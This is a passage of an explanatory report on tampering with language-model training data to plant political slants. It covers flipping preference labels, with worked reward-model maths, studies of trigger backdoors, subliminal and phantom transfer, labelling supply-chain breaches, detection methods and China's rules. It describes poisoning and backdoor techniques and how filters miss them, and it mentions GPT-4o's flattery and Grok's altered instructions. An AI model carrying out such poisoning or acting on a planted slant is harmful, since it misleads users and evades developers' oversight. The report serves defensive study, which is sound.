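Concentration makes a language more exposed to its national media, whatever those media are like. Danish and Icelandic are about as concentrated as Turkmen, but Denmark and Iceland have a free press, and models did not favour their governments in the same way. The influence can also spread to other languages. In the Llama experiment, simplified Chinese news changed answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese more than in Russian or Spanish, probably because these languages share written characters and therefore tokens. People in Taiwan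 and Hong Kong write in traditional characters, so mainland media could also tilt the answers they receive.

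## How could labellers, contractors or insiders tilt a model?

Labellers and contractors could tilt a model by writing slanted example answers, or by repeatedly marking the more slanted of two answers as better. An insider could do the same, or change the instructions that labellers follow. In experiments, 50 to 200 example answers were enough to shift a commercial model's politics, while slanted preference labels had less predictable effects. The best-known incidents at labelling firms and AI companies involved exposed files, disrupted training and altered instructions. None is a confirmed case of a labeller sabotaging a model for ideological reasons.

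### How choices become scores

Example answers train the chatbot directly, but preference data usually works through a second model, called a reward model, which learns to predict labellers' choices. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers typically make one by modifying a language model so that it outputs a single number, the score of an answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, give the standard formula for turning scores into predicted choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

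P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If a share p of the labels favours A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the log-odds of that share:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same formula.

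### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 comparisons, of which 200, or 0.2 per cent, concern the river treaty. Each sets a balanced answer against one that calls the treaty a surrender, and 80 per cent of honest labels favour the balanced answer. The score gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If someone flips 30 per cent of the treaty labels at random, the share favouring the balanced answer becomes

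0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent,

and the gap shrinks to ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. Flipping half of the labels brings the share to 50 per cent and the gap to zero.

Half of the treaty labels is 100 labels, or 0.1 per cent of the dataset. Labellers often disagree. If 20 per cent of all labels normally go against the majority view, the sabotage raises that figure to 20.06 per cent, so a check of the overall error rate would miss it.

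The effect on the chatbot also depends on the strength of the penalty, usually written β. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer beforehand, the ideal result of training is a ratio of balanced to surrender answers of

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

The table uses β = 0.1, a common setting.

| Treaty labels flipped | Labels favouring the balanced answer | Score gap | Balanced answers per surrender answer |
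|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | about 1,000,000 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | about 130 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 | about 0.09 |

Real chatbots do not reach these extremes, because developers stop training much earlier and reward models also apply what they learn from other subjects. But the calculation suggests that a saboteur gains little until the majority on a topic favours the saboteur's answer. After that, even a small majority for the surrender answer could produce a chatbot that nearly always gives it.

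A few dishonest labellers in a large workforce would therefore struggle to reverse an 80 per cent majority. A group would have to judge more than 37.5 per cent of the treaty comparisons and always choose the surrender answer, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A subcontractor that handles all the work in one language could easily have that large a share.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum for the number of labels an attacker must flip. For a simplified type of model trained with DPO, it is

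flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β),

where ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest labels pull the model away from the attacker's goal. Honest labels on the treaty add to this pull, but labels on cookery or programming presumably add very little, so a larger dataset is not much protection if the extra labels concern other subjects. The formula gives only a lower limit. An attacker might need many more flips, and working out which labels to flip is a hard computational problem in its own right.

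### Experiments with poisoned preferences

The early experiments had no political aim. In 2023, Wang and colleagues flipped labels to make a chatbot wordier. They took a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons, in which labellers had marked the safer of two answers, and flipped 5 per cent of the labels to favour longer answers. The average answer from a 7-billion-parameter model grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only from 69.9 to 69.0 per cent, but the share of the chatbot's answers that were harmful rose from 7.4 to 9.9 per cent.

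Length resembles slant in that the labellers were judging something else and nobody was checking for it. But 5 per cent of that dataset is about 16,500 labels, far more than one person could easily supply. The researchers could also search the whole dataset for the most useful labels to flip, which an ordinary contractor could not. When they picked suitable labels at random, answers grew to only 74 tokens.

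In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3 per cent of the comparisons in a public dataset so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen political subject, such as Trump or immigration, whenever the question contained a trigger phrase. They tested 22 open models. Mentions of Trump rose by 1.3 percentage points in one model and by 95.9 in another. Larger models were not consistently safer. Most models behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent.

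The attack required rewriting answers, so it would suit a company that supplies finished data better than a labeller who only picks between two texts. The experiment measured whether a model mentioned Trump, not whether it praised or criticised him.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. Their own figures suggest a steeper curve. For Qwen1.5 14B, one of the most vulnerable models, they fitted the share of answers that mentioned Trump as

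f = e^(182.4r − 5.82),

where r is the poisoned share of the data. That gives about 2 per cent of answers at r = 1 per cent, 11 per cent at 2 per cent, and 71 per cent at 3 per cent. On this curve, a saboteur with a third of the data that Fu and colleagues used would have achieved almost nothing.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that is closer to slant. The aim was to make two open models speak negatively about AI whenever they were asked about it. The researchers poisoned a tenth of the preference pairs. The models learned to rank the negative answer above the neutral one, but this only partly carried over to the answers they wrote. This may be because DPO teaches a model which of two answers is better without necessarily making the better one likely.

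### Votes from ordinary users

Developers also collect preference data from the public, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a user with no special access could exploit this feedback. Such a user cannot write training text, but can word questions so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, and then approve that answer.

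The researchers simulated the feedback and trained an open model of 7 billion parameters on 2,000 votes, 200 of them malicious. In multiple-choice tests, the model had chosen a false claim about an invented animal 5 per cent of the time before the training, and chose it as much as 65 per cent of the time afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. It was still 73 per cent when 100 malicious votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, so here too the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share.

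When the researchers asked open questions instead, the model went back to its original answers in both of these tests, even with up to 2,000 malicious votes. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers only 16 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues call their results with DPO, another training method, comparable, but the multiple-choice figure was only 11 per cent.

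The exception was computer code, where the attack made the model write insecure code in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something new. A political slant may be more like insecure code than the invented animal, because a model can usually already argue both sides of a dispute. The study didn't test this, and commercial developers may filter votes in ways outsiders cannot see.

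User votes have affected a commercial chatbot without any attack. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' votes had probably made the problem worse.

### Slanted example answers

Stronger evidence about political slant comes from fine-tuning on example answers. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write left- and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics in American politics. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on sets of up to about 1,000 of these answers, with each set covering one topic and leaning one way. They then scored the models on every topic, from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

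Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including ones missing from the training examples. Right-leaning answers about race, for instance, made GPT-3.5 lean strongly to the right on science. In a test with only 100 examples, left-leaning answers about gender moved Llama 2's score on immigration from near neutral to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning answers hardly changed that score, though they shifted the model on race and the economy. A slant also remained when the researchers mixed 1,000 political examples into a general set of 52,000.

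GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged the results, so it may have been reacting to its own partisan phrasing. The researchers therefore gave the models a 62-question political test with its own scoring formula, and the models again moved in the intended direction. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) extended the approach to a finer range of positions, from progressive left to conservative right. Fine-tuning moved three open models towards these positions much more effectively than instructions did.

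The answers in those studies were about politics, so a reviewer might have noticed the slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used less obvious material on a newer model, GPT-4.1. Each of their main datasets contained 200 answers on economics, written in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and acceptable to moderation filters. The right-leaning set moved the model's answers to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning set moved them to the left. On eight open questions about social groups, 28 per cent of the right-leaning model's answers contained extreme views, while none of the original model's did.

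The researchers also tried datasets that a business might collect for its own use. Training on fifty workplace-advice answers, which tended to explain individual complaints in structural terms, shifted the model to the left about 90 per cent as much as the left-leaning economics set did. Someone writing such answers might have no political aim, and a manager who read all fifty might see only competent advice. Even the economics answers that the researchers meant to be balanced moved the model to the right.

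Other results in the same study were smaller. On an independent set of survey questions, the model's partisan score started at 0.05, and was 0.01 after right-leaning training or 0.07 after left-leaning training. The shifts in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, were between a fifth and about half the size of those in GPT-4.1. When an equal number of general examples was added, the leftward shift roughly halved, and the rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten subject areas. Chen and colleagues found that a slant survived much heavier dilution, but they used more examples and an older model. Neither team tested the effect of hiding a few hundred slanted answers in the far larger datasets that major developers use, so these results apply best to companies that adapt an existing model with their own small dataset.

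A saboteur's training might also have unexpected effects. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer teams from America's coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The political answers of both versions changed considerably, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side.

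### The labelling supply chain

Large developers buy much of their labelling from data companies, which recruit contractors and may pass work on to other firms. Mercor, for example, finds specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Because competing developers can depend on the same supplier, a slant among its contractors could reach several models.

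Contractors follow written guidelines, and whoever writes them has to settle some political questions. These might include whether a balanced answer gives both sides equal space, or whether the river treaty counts as disputed. The writer has more influence than any individual labeller, because every labeller applies the guidelines. The labellers' agreement then makes the labels look reliable. Some guidelines are openly political. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had told the workers who train its chatbot, Grok, to look out for "woke ideology".

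Honest labellers can also introduce systematic errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses what happens if they favour answers that agree with the opinion in the user's question. The model would then agree both with users who call a treaty a surrender and with users who call it a triumph, so neither side of the dispute would benefit overall. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a labeller's judgements shift as their own state changes during the work.

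Language models now do a lot of the labelling. GPT-4, for example, scored the answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Fu, Hillel and their colleagues used. A labelling model can have political tendencies. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports a test of three open models on tweets about abortion. According to the reference labels, 67.5 per cent of the tweets opposed abortion. With a neutral prompt, the models put that share between 27.9 and 43.9 per cent, because they classified many of the opposing tweets as taking no side. The best combination of model and prompt reached 53.9 per cent.

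Classifying tweets is a different task from choosing the better of two answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference data. Still, a developer that uses a single model to label data risks repeating the same error throughout the dataset, whereas some of the errors made by a varied group of people would cancel out.

### What the known incidents involved

In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, another large data company, had been managing clients' projects in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes 85 documents, totalling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. They included training data and at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Some files were editable, so an outsider with the link might have been able to change what labellers read, though there is no evidence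 that anybody did. A newspaper report reposted by Awesome Capital (2025) said there was no indication that the files had led to a breach, and Scale AI said it had switched off public sharing.

Hackers broke into Mercor in 2026 through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source program the company used, as TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) explains. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the hackers may have obtained personal data and details of how leading models are trained. At least seven class-action lawsuits followed, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

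These accounts of the Mercor breach describe stolen information, not altered labels. Stolen guidelines could still help a later attacker by showing what reviewers look for and which contractors work on which project. The breach also shows that an outsider could reach a labelling company's systems.

The clearest case of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of a research model. The company said its commercial models were unaffected and that reports of enormous losses were exaggerated. The case shows that a junior employee can have enough access to damage a training run. But the intern disrupted the training rather than teaching a model a particular view, and nothing in ByteDance's account suggests a political motive.

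The xAI case was political but did not involve training data. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company could undo this by restoring the old text, without retraining the model. Users noticed within hours because the replies were out of place. A labeller who preferred slightly warmer answers about one party would leave no such sign, and their labels could look just like those of an honest colleague with strong opinions.

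## Can tampering be detected, and what can developers do?

Developers can detect some kinds of tampering, but no known check catches them all. Hashes and signatures reveal whether anyone has changed stored data, filters can remove text from known propaganda sites, and tests on the finished model can expose a slant that shows up in ordinary answers. These defences are weaker when the text was already slanted when the developer collected it, or when the slant appears only in answers about a certain name.

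### What a signature proves

*AI Data Security* (2025) sets out controls for protecting data before training. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, but much of it applies to developers too.

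The agencies recommend the same hash checks that already protect some lists of images. Anyone who revises the data should also add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A ledger that nobody can rewrite should record where the data came from and every later change. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should cancel the run.

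These measures stop the buyer of an expired domain from swapping a picture, and they make it hard for a hacker to alter stored preference labels unnoticed. If developers later discover that a labelling firm supplied slanted answers, they can use the ledger to find which batches to remove.

But a signature proves only who approved the data and that nobody has changed it since, not that the data was sound when it was signed. If a hired writer's example answer calls the river treaty a surrender and a supervisor signs the batch, the signature will be valid even though the answer is slanted. Similarly, the guidance says that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, provide context but cannot show on their own whether the content is true.

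Access controls limit who can read or edit the data. They would have kept strangers out of Scale AI's editable documents, but they cannot stop a labeller from tampering with the labels they are hired to write. The NSA recommends that suppliers formally certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate without ever having checked for a political slant, because it covers only known problems.

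Crawled web pages are harder to protect, because they change constantly for innocent reasons and there is no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This works against someone who controls one site. But the Pravda network publishes the same article on many sites, and state-scripted news appears in many newspapers, so a consensus rule could favour both over a single independent report.

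Some of the other advice also suits ordinary sabotage better than ideology. The agencies say that slow changes in a model's performance more likely reflect natural drift in its input data, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. Labellers with a mild preference for one party would produce a slow change. The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. That may help on a subject such as the treaty, but it did not stop Souly and colleagues' backdoor. The agencies describe filtering web-scale data as "a best-effort endeavor".

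### Searching the crawl

DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and removing propaganda before training. Removal is easy when the web address identifies the source. A developer could drop every page from the English Pravda site with one rule, but that rule would miss copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state's wording.

A search for wording, like the one in that study, would catch more copies. But it would also flag articles that quote an official statement to criticise it, and it would miss a new article that makes the same argument in different words.

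Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, so that software could remove them or filter them more strictly. A developer could also give less weight to pages where people can post without an account, or compare snapshots of a page from different crawls to find text that users have added. The comparison cannot detect a comment already present in the first snapshot, and it flags honest comments along with planted ones. Removing all comments would also discard the corrections that readers post under false stories.

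Website owners could reduce the problem at its source by requiring accounts and limiting how often people can post. WordPress ran 85.2 per cent of the pages with comment systems that Graf and colleagues examined, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments in their tests. Changing those defaults could therefore affect a large part of the web.

### Checking labels by topic

A check of the overall error rate would miss slanted labels on one subject, but a check of that subject alone could find them easily. In the worked example in the previous section, 200 of 100,000 comparisons concerned the treaty, and labellers normally went against the majority view 20 per cent of the time. The expected chance variation in that figure, or standard error, is

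√(0.2 × 0.8 / n),

where n is the number of labels. For the whole dataset it is 0.13 percentage points, so the rise from 20 to 20.06 per cent would be lost in the noise. For the 200 treaty labels it is 2.8 points. Flipping half of them would raise disagreement on the treaty from 20 to 50 per cent, more than ten times the standard error.

The normal rate is hard to establish. A developer could have a second supplier judge a sample of the same comparisons, or compare contractors who worked on the same topic. If one subcontractor handles all the work in a language, there is nobody to compare it with. Topics with few comparisons are also harder to check. With 20 comparisons, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and a developer who checks hundreds of such topics will see many false alarms.

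Even a clear difference does not prove sabotage, because two groups of honest labellers from opposite sides of the river might disagree about the treaty just as strongly. The developer would then have to decide which view to use, or whether to train the model to present both.

### What filtering removes

A developer who removes a propaganda source from the training data also removes evidence of what that source claims. A model trained without text from RT may be worse at recognising the Russian government's arguments or explaining them to a historian.

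Filtering can also introduce the developer's own slant. Suppose again that 300 web pages repeat the official view of the treaty and 700 dispute it. If a developer classifies 200 of the official pages as propaganda and drops them, the official share falls from 30 per cent to

100 / (100 + 700) = 12.5 per cent.

This causes the same kind of shift as a censor deleting critical pages, but in the opposite direction. The developer's deletions may be justified if the pages were copies of one article, but they are harder to justify if the pages were separate arguments that the developer found unconvincing.

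The choice of sources is a political judgement too. Blocking Russian and Chinese state broadcasters but not American and European ones implies that the American and European ones are more reliable. This may be justified, for example by their editorial independence, but the developer should state the criterion and apply it to every government's broadcasters. A milder option is to keep the pages but reduce their weight in training, which limits their influence without removing the evidence they contain.

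### When the data looks harmless

All these checks depend on a reviewer or filter being able to recognise slanted data, but in some experiments the training data contained no examples of the planted behaviour.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, searched for texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same way as a secret prompt and its secret response. They put only those substitute texts in the training data, so a search of the corpus for the secret response would have found nothing. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens was enough for a model to learn the response.

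The planted texts in the experiment were incoherent, and an ordinary quality classifier rated every one as low quality, although Graf and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that malicious behaviour can come from benign-looking data. The experiment shows that a developer cannot rely on searching for a planted statement, but it does not show that this kind of poison would get past normal filters. The attacker also needed to know the model's general design and how it splits text into tokens.

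Subliminal learning is harder to filter. Cloud and colleagues named the effect in 2025 after finding that one model could pick up another's preference from data that never mentioned it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as the wolf, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

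Before this training, the Qwen model named the wolf 8.9 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so 20.8 per cent of the time with a setting that Cloud and colleagues had used, and 50.4 per cent with the best setting tested. The training data contained only lists of numbers, so no reviewer could have found any mention of wolves in it.

The setting concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them:

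W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where W₀ holds the original weights, B and A are small matrices that the training adjusts, r is their rank, or size, and α controls the strength of the correction. The table shows how often the student named the wolf at three ranks. The "instruction" is a standing line telling the model which company's chatbot it is.

| Instruction in training | Instruction in test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
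|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The effect was strong at some LoRA ranks and weak at others. It largely disappeared when the instruction changed between training and testing, and it vanished when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights instead of using LoRA. They conclude that it is a fragile way to transmit a trait. That fragility could also mislead a tester, because a student model that seems normal under one instruction may show a strong preference for wolves under another.

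Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love wolves shifts the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, in a consistent direction. They measured this shift as

v = average of [h(trait instruction, prompt) − h(neutral instruction, prompt)],

where h stands for the activations. A student trained on the teacher's output learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the effect. The theory also predicted fairly well which animals would work. For four of the 16 they tested, adding the shift directly to the model never made it name the animal, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either.

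This would explain why the teacher and student normally need a shared base model, a condition that *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also describes. Different models represent the same idea by different internal shifts, so the traces that one leaves in a list of numbers have little effect on another. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the finding to training in which a model acting as judge scores the student's answers. The student picked up the judge's preference through the scores, but the researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model. The effect does not seem to build up over successive models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), seven traits weakened or held steady over repeated rounds of training, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

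### Hidden political preferences

A developer could avoid most subliminal learning by not training on text from a related model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also transfer between different models when the teacher model answers a broad range of questions.

That exception comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which planted political and religious preferences. The researchers told a teacher model to favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday requests concisely. They then removed every answer that matched a list of about 100 telltale patterns for each target, or that a judging model flagged for any sign of the preference. The remaining answers looked like examples of concise writing. Google's Gemma 3 produced the answers in the main tests, but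 training on them also changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not derive from Gemma 3.

The researchers tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. Some were far stronger than a real developer could manage, such as a judging model that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country.

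| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Models trained on clean answers almost never named these targets. The informed judge flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned answers, about the same as the false-alarm rate on clean data. Paraphrasing worked better, especially for Stalin. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

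Nobody knows exactly which features of the text carry the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, models learn to associate a subject with subtle habits of wording. For example, one answer that the judge removed from the British dataset listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party, and the paraphrasing model changed this to "trash bags". One such word isn't evidence of bias, but thousands of similar choices may be enough to shift a model's preferences.

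The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers. A company that supplies a whole fine-tuning set could therefore use the method, but a single contractor or website owner probably could not. Naming Reagan as a favourite leader is also a narrow test, and the study did not measure whether the models gave slanted accounts of his policies.

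### Testing the finished model

A developer can also look for a slant in the model's answers without knowing which data caused it. Asking the same question in two languages, as Waight and colleagues did, can reveal the influence of one country's media, but not a slant that is equally strong in both languages.

Direct questions also help detect a slant that is always present. Draganov and colleagues asked their models about their favourite things and had GPT-5 judge whether the answers seemed off. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every test of the models with a general preference for Reagan, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. The method did much worse on models that favoured Catholicism only when a question mentioned Reagan. An automated audit, in which one model questions another, barely distinguished either kind of slanted model from a clean one.

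Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, anticipated this problem before chatbots were widely used. They trained a news summariser to write positive summaries whenever an article contained a chosen name. When the name was "Twitter", the share of positive summaries for articles containing it rose from 41.2 to 69.5 per cent, while summaries of other articles hardly changed. The slanted summaries were still reasonably accurate, and their score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 39.3.

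Unlike an ordinary backdoor, "spinning" does not make a model produce an obvious error. An article can have several fair summaries, and the model produces a flattering one. The slant could also spread through training data. When researchers added about 80,000 of a spinning model's summaries to another model's training set, the second model's share of positive summaries rose by 12.5 percentage points on articles with the trigger.

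They proposed a way to detect spinning. The tester inserts each name from a list into many test articles, measures how much the summaries change, and flags a name if

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24,

where x is the average change for that name, M is the median change across all names, and MAD is the median distance from M. In a test with 40 company names, the method correctly identified "Twitter". It also gave a high score to "Facebook", probably because the two words have similar meanings to the model.

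The method works only if the trigger is on the list, and each name on it requires another run through all the test articles. Politicians pose a further problem, because even an untampered model should write differently about Stalin and a little-known mayor. A developer could compare the model with an earlier version, but this works only if that version is clean.

Tracing a slant to its source is harder than detecting it. The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare their answers. Training costs too much for anyone to do this for every suspicious page. DFRLab's completion test is much cheaper, but it relies on memorised passages, and a model may not have memorised any if its slant comes from thousands of differently worded pages.

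*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify a planted trait without the training data, by examining how fine-tuning changed the student model's weights. This could help a company check a model someone else fine-tuned. But the method relies on a separate LoRA correction, which pretraining on a mixed corpus does not produce.

### Can more training remove a slant?

Later training removed most of the company preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model and nearly all of the language-switching behavior that Souly and colleagues had planted. DFRLab says that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain", but these results do not support that as a general rule.

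The experiments on slanted example answers also count against the claim. If 200 answers on economics can shift GPT-4.1's political leaning, a few hundred that lean the other way can presumably shift it back. However, the developer has to know which subject needs correcting and what a balanced answer looks like. A correction can also introduce its own slant, as Graham and colleagues' attempt at balanced economics answers showed.

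DFRLab's claim is more accurate for hidden triggers, such as the one that survived several stages of clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Broad preferences can persist too, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and in the commercial models that Messing tested in Chinese and English. It is unclear whether the models' developers had tried to remove the difference between the two languages.

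Retraining may not work either, because a developer who reuses the same crawl and filters will probably get much the same slant. To avoid this, they would have to identify the documents responsible, which they may not have been able to do the first time. For a slant on a known subject, it makes sense to try corrective fine-tuning first, test the result with new questions in several languages, and retrain fully only if that fails.

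### What outsiders can check

The NSA and its partners say companies should ideally attest to how they filter their data and publish evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. Outsiders can examine the filters behind Olmo 3, but not those behind most commercial models. DFRLab, for example, had to infer from Llama's answers what Meta's filters had let through. Nief and colleagues could not study subliminal learning in OpenAI's models in the same way as in open ones, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

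Keeping filters secret has some security value because, as Graf and colleagues point out, attackers can use published filters to test whether their text would get through. But published filters also allowed the researchers to measure how many planted comments would survive. A company could reduce the risk by withholding the exact filter settings and publishing results instead, such as the share of planted test documents that its filters caught, broken down by language and topic. Independent auditors with access to the data could then check those figures without making the filters public.

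## How do China's rules treat training data and ideology?

Chinese officials regard contaminated training data as a threat to national security and the political order. Under China's rules, developers are expected to record where their data came from, screen it for forbidden content, and train and examine the people who label it. These controls make tampering harder and also keep out political views that the Communist Party rejects.

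### What the ministry warned about

On 5 August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that false, fabricated and biased text was polluting the data AI relies on. According to Zou's *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (2025), the ministry said the harms could include manipulated markets, public panic and wrong medical diagnoses. It also warned of "recursive pollution", in which false text from one model ends up in the training data of later ones. Three weeks earlier it had warned that AI in the wrong hands could become a "hidden weapon" and stir up ideological confrontation, according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025).

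According to the August warning, harmful output can rise by 11.2 per cent if 0.01 per cent of the training text is false. Zou reports that the ministry was citing research but does not name a study. It is unclear what counted as harmful, or whether the rise is relative or in percentage points. If 10 per cent of a model's answers were harmful to begin with, a relative rise would bring that to 11.1 per cent, while a rise in percentage points would bring it to 21.2 per cent.

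An effect at that share is plausible, because the same share of planted text shifted company preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments, at least before fine-tuning. But a small share of a large corpus is a lot of text. Zou's article puts the training data of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, at 14.8 trillion tokens, and

14.8 trillion × 0.0001 ≈ 1.5 billion tokens,

or about 1.5 million pages of 1,000 tokens each.

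The ministry's warning of 21 April 2026 was more openly political. Wang (2026) sets out the text in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”*, an article for the state broadcaster CCTV. The ministry described two methods. In data poisoning, attackers flood the web with false content that models pick up in training or through retrieval. In model poisoning, they use fine-tuning, a plug-in or an altered interface to plant a backdoor, so that the model gives a preset false answer only when a question contains a certain keyword or product type. The ministry also described an industry that sells the software, text and accounts for this work. Parts of the industry operate across borders, and the ministry said foreign forces could easily exploit them. It warned that hostile forces abroad "may" use these channels to spread political rumours, smear the Party and carry out ideological infiltration.

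Neither the April text nor Zou's account of the August warning names a foreign government, organisation or incident. Zou's article does include a foreign example, but it comes from Zhang Xi, a professor of cyber security in Beijing, who said that foreign-developed models had generated separatist content about Xizang, the Chinese government's name for Tibet. A model trained on ordinary foreign text could also argue for Tibetan independence, so the example is not evidence that anyone planted data. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, said in the same article that attempts to manipulate AI were usually isolated acts, not coordinated conspiracies.

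Other official statements show how the idea became political. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) cites a March 2026 commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, in which Miao Wei, a senior political adviser, listed "value infiltration" and "model poisoning" among the risks of AI. It also cites a December 2025 ministry post about models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". That complaint could be true even if nobody attacked the models, and Waight and colleagues' vaccine test gives it some support.

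### The trade in chatbot answers

The April warning followed a scandal about advertising. On 15 March 2026, CCTV's annual consumer rights programme exposed firms that sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means publishing web content so that chatbots will cite or recommend it. In the programme's demonstration, according to China Media Project, an industry insider invented a wristband called the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing", and used a program sold openly online to generate reviews by imaginary customers and experts. A popular chatbot was soon recommending the wristband, and three days later several were. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) puts the number of fake articles at just over ten.

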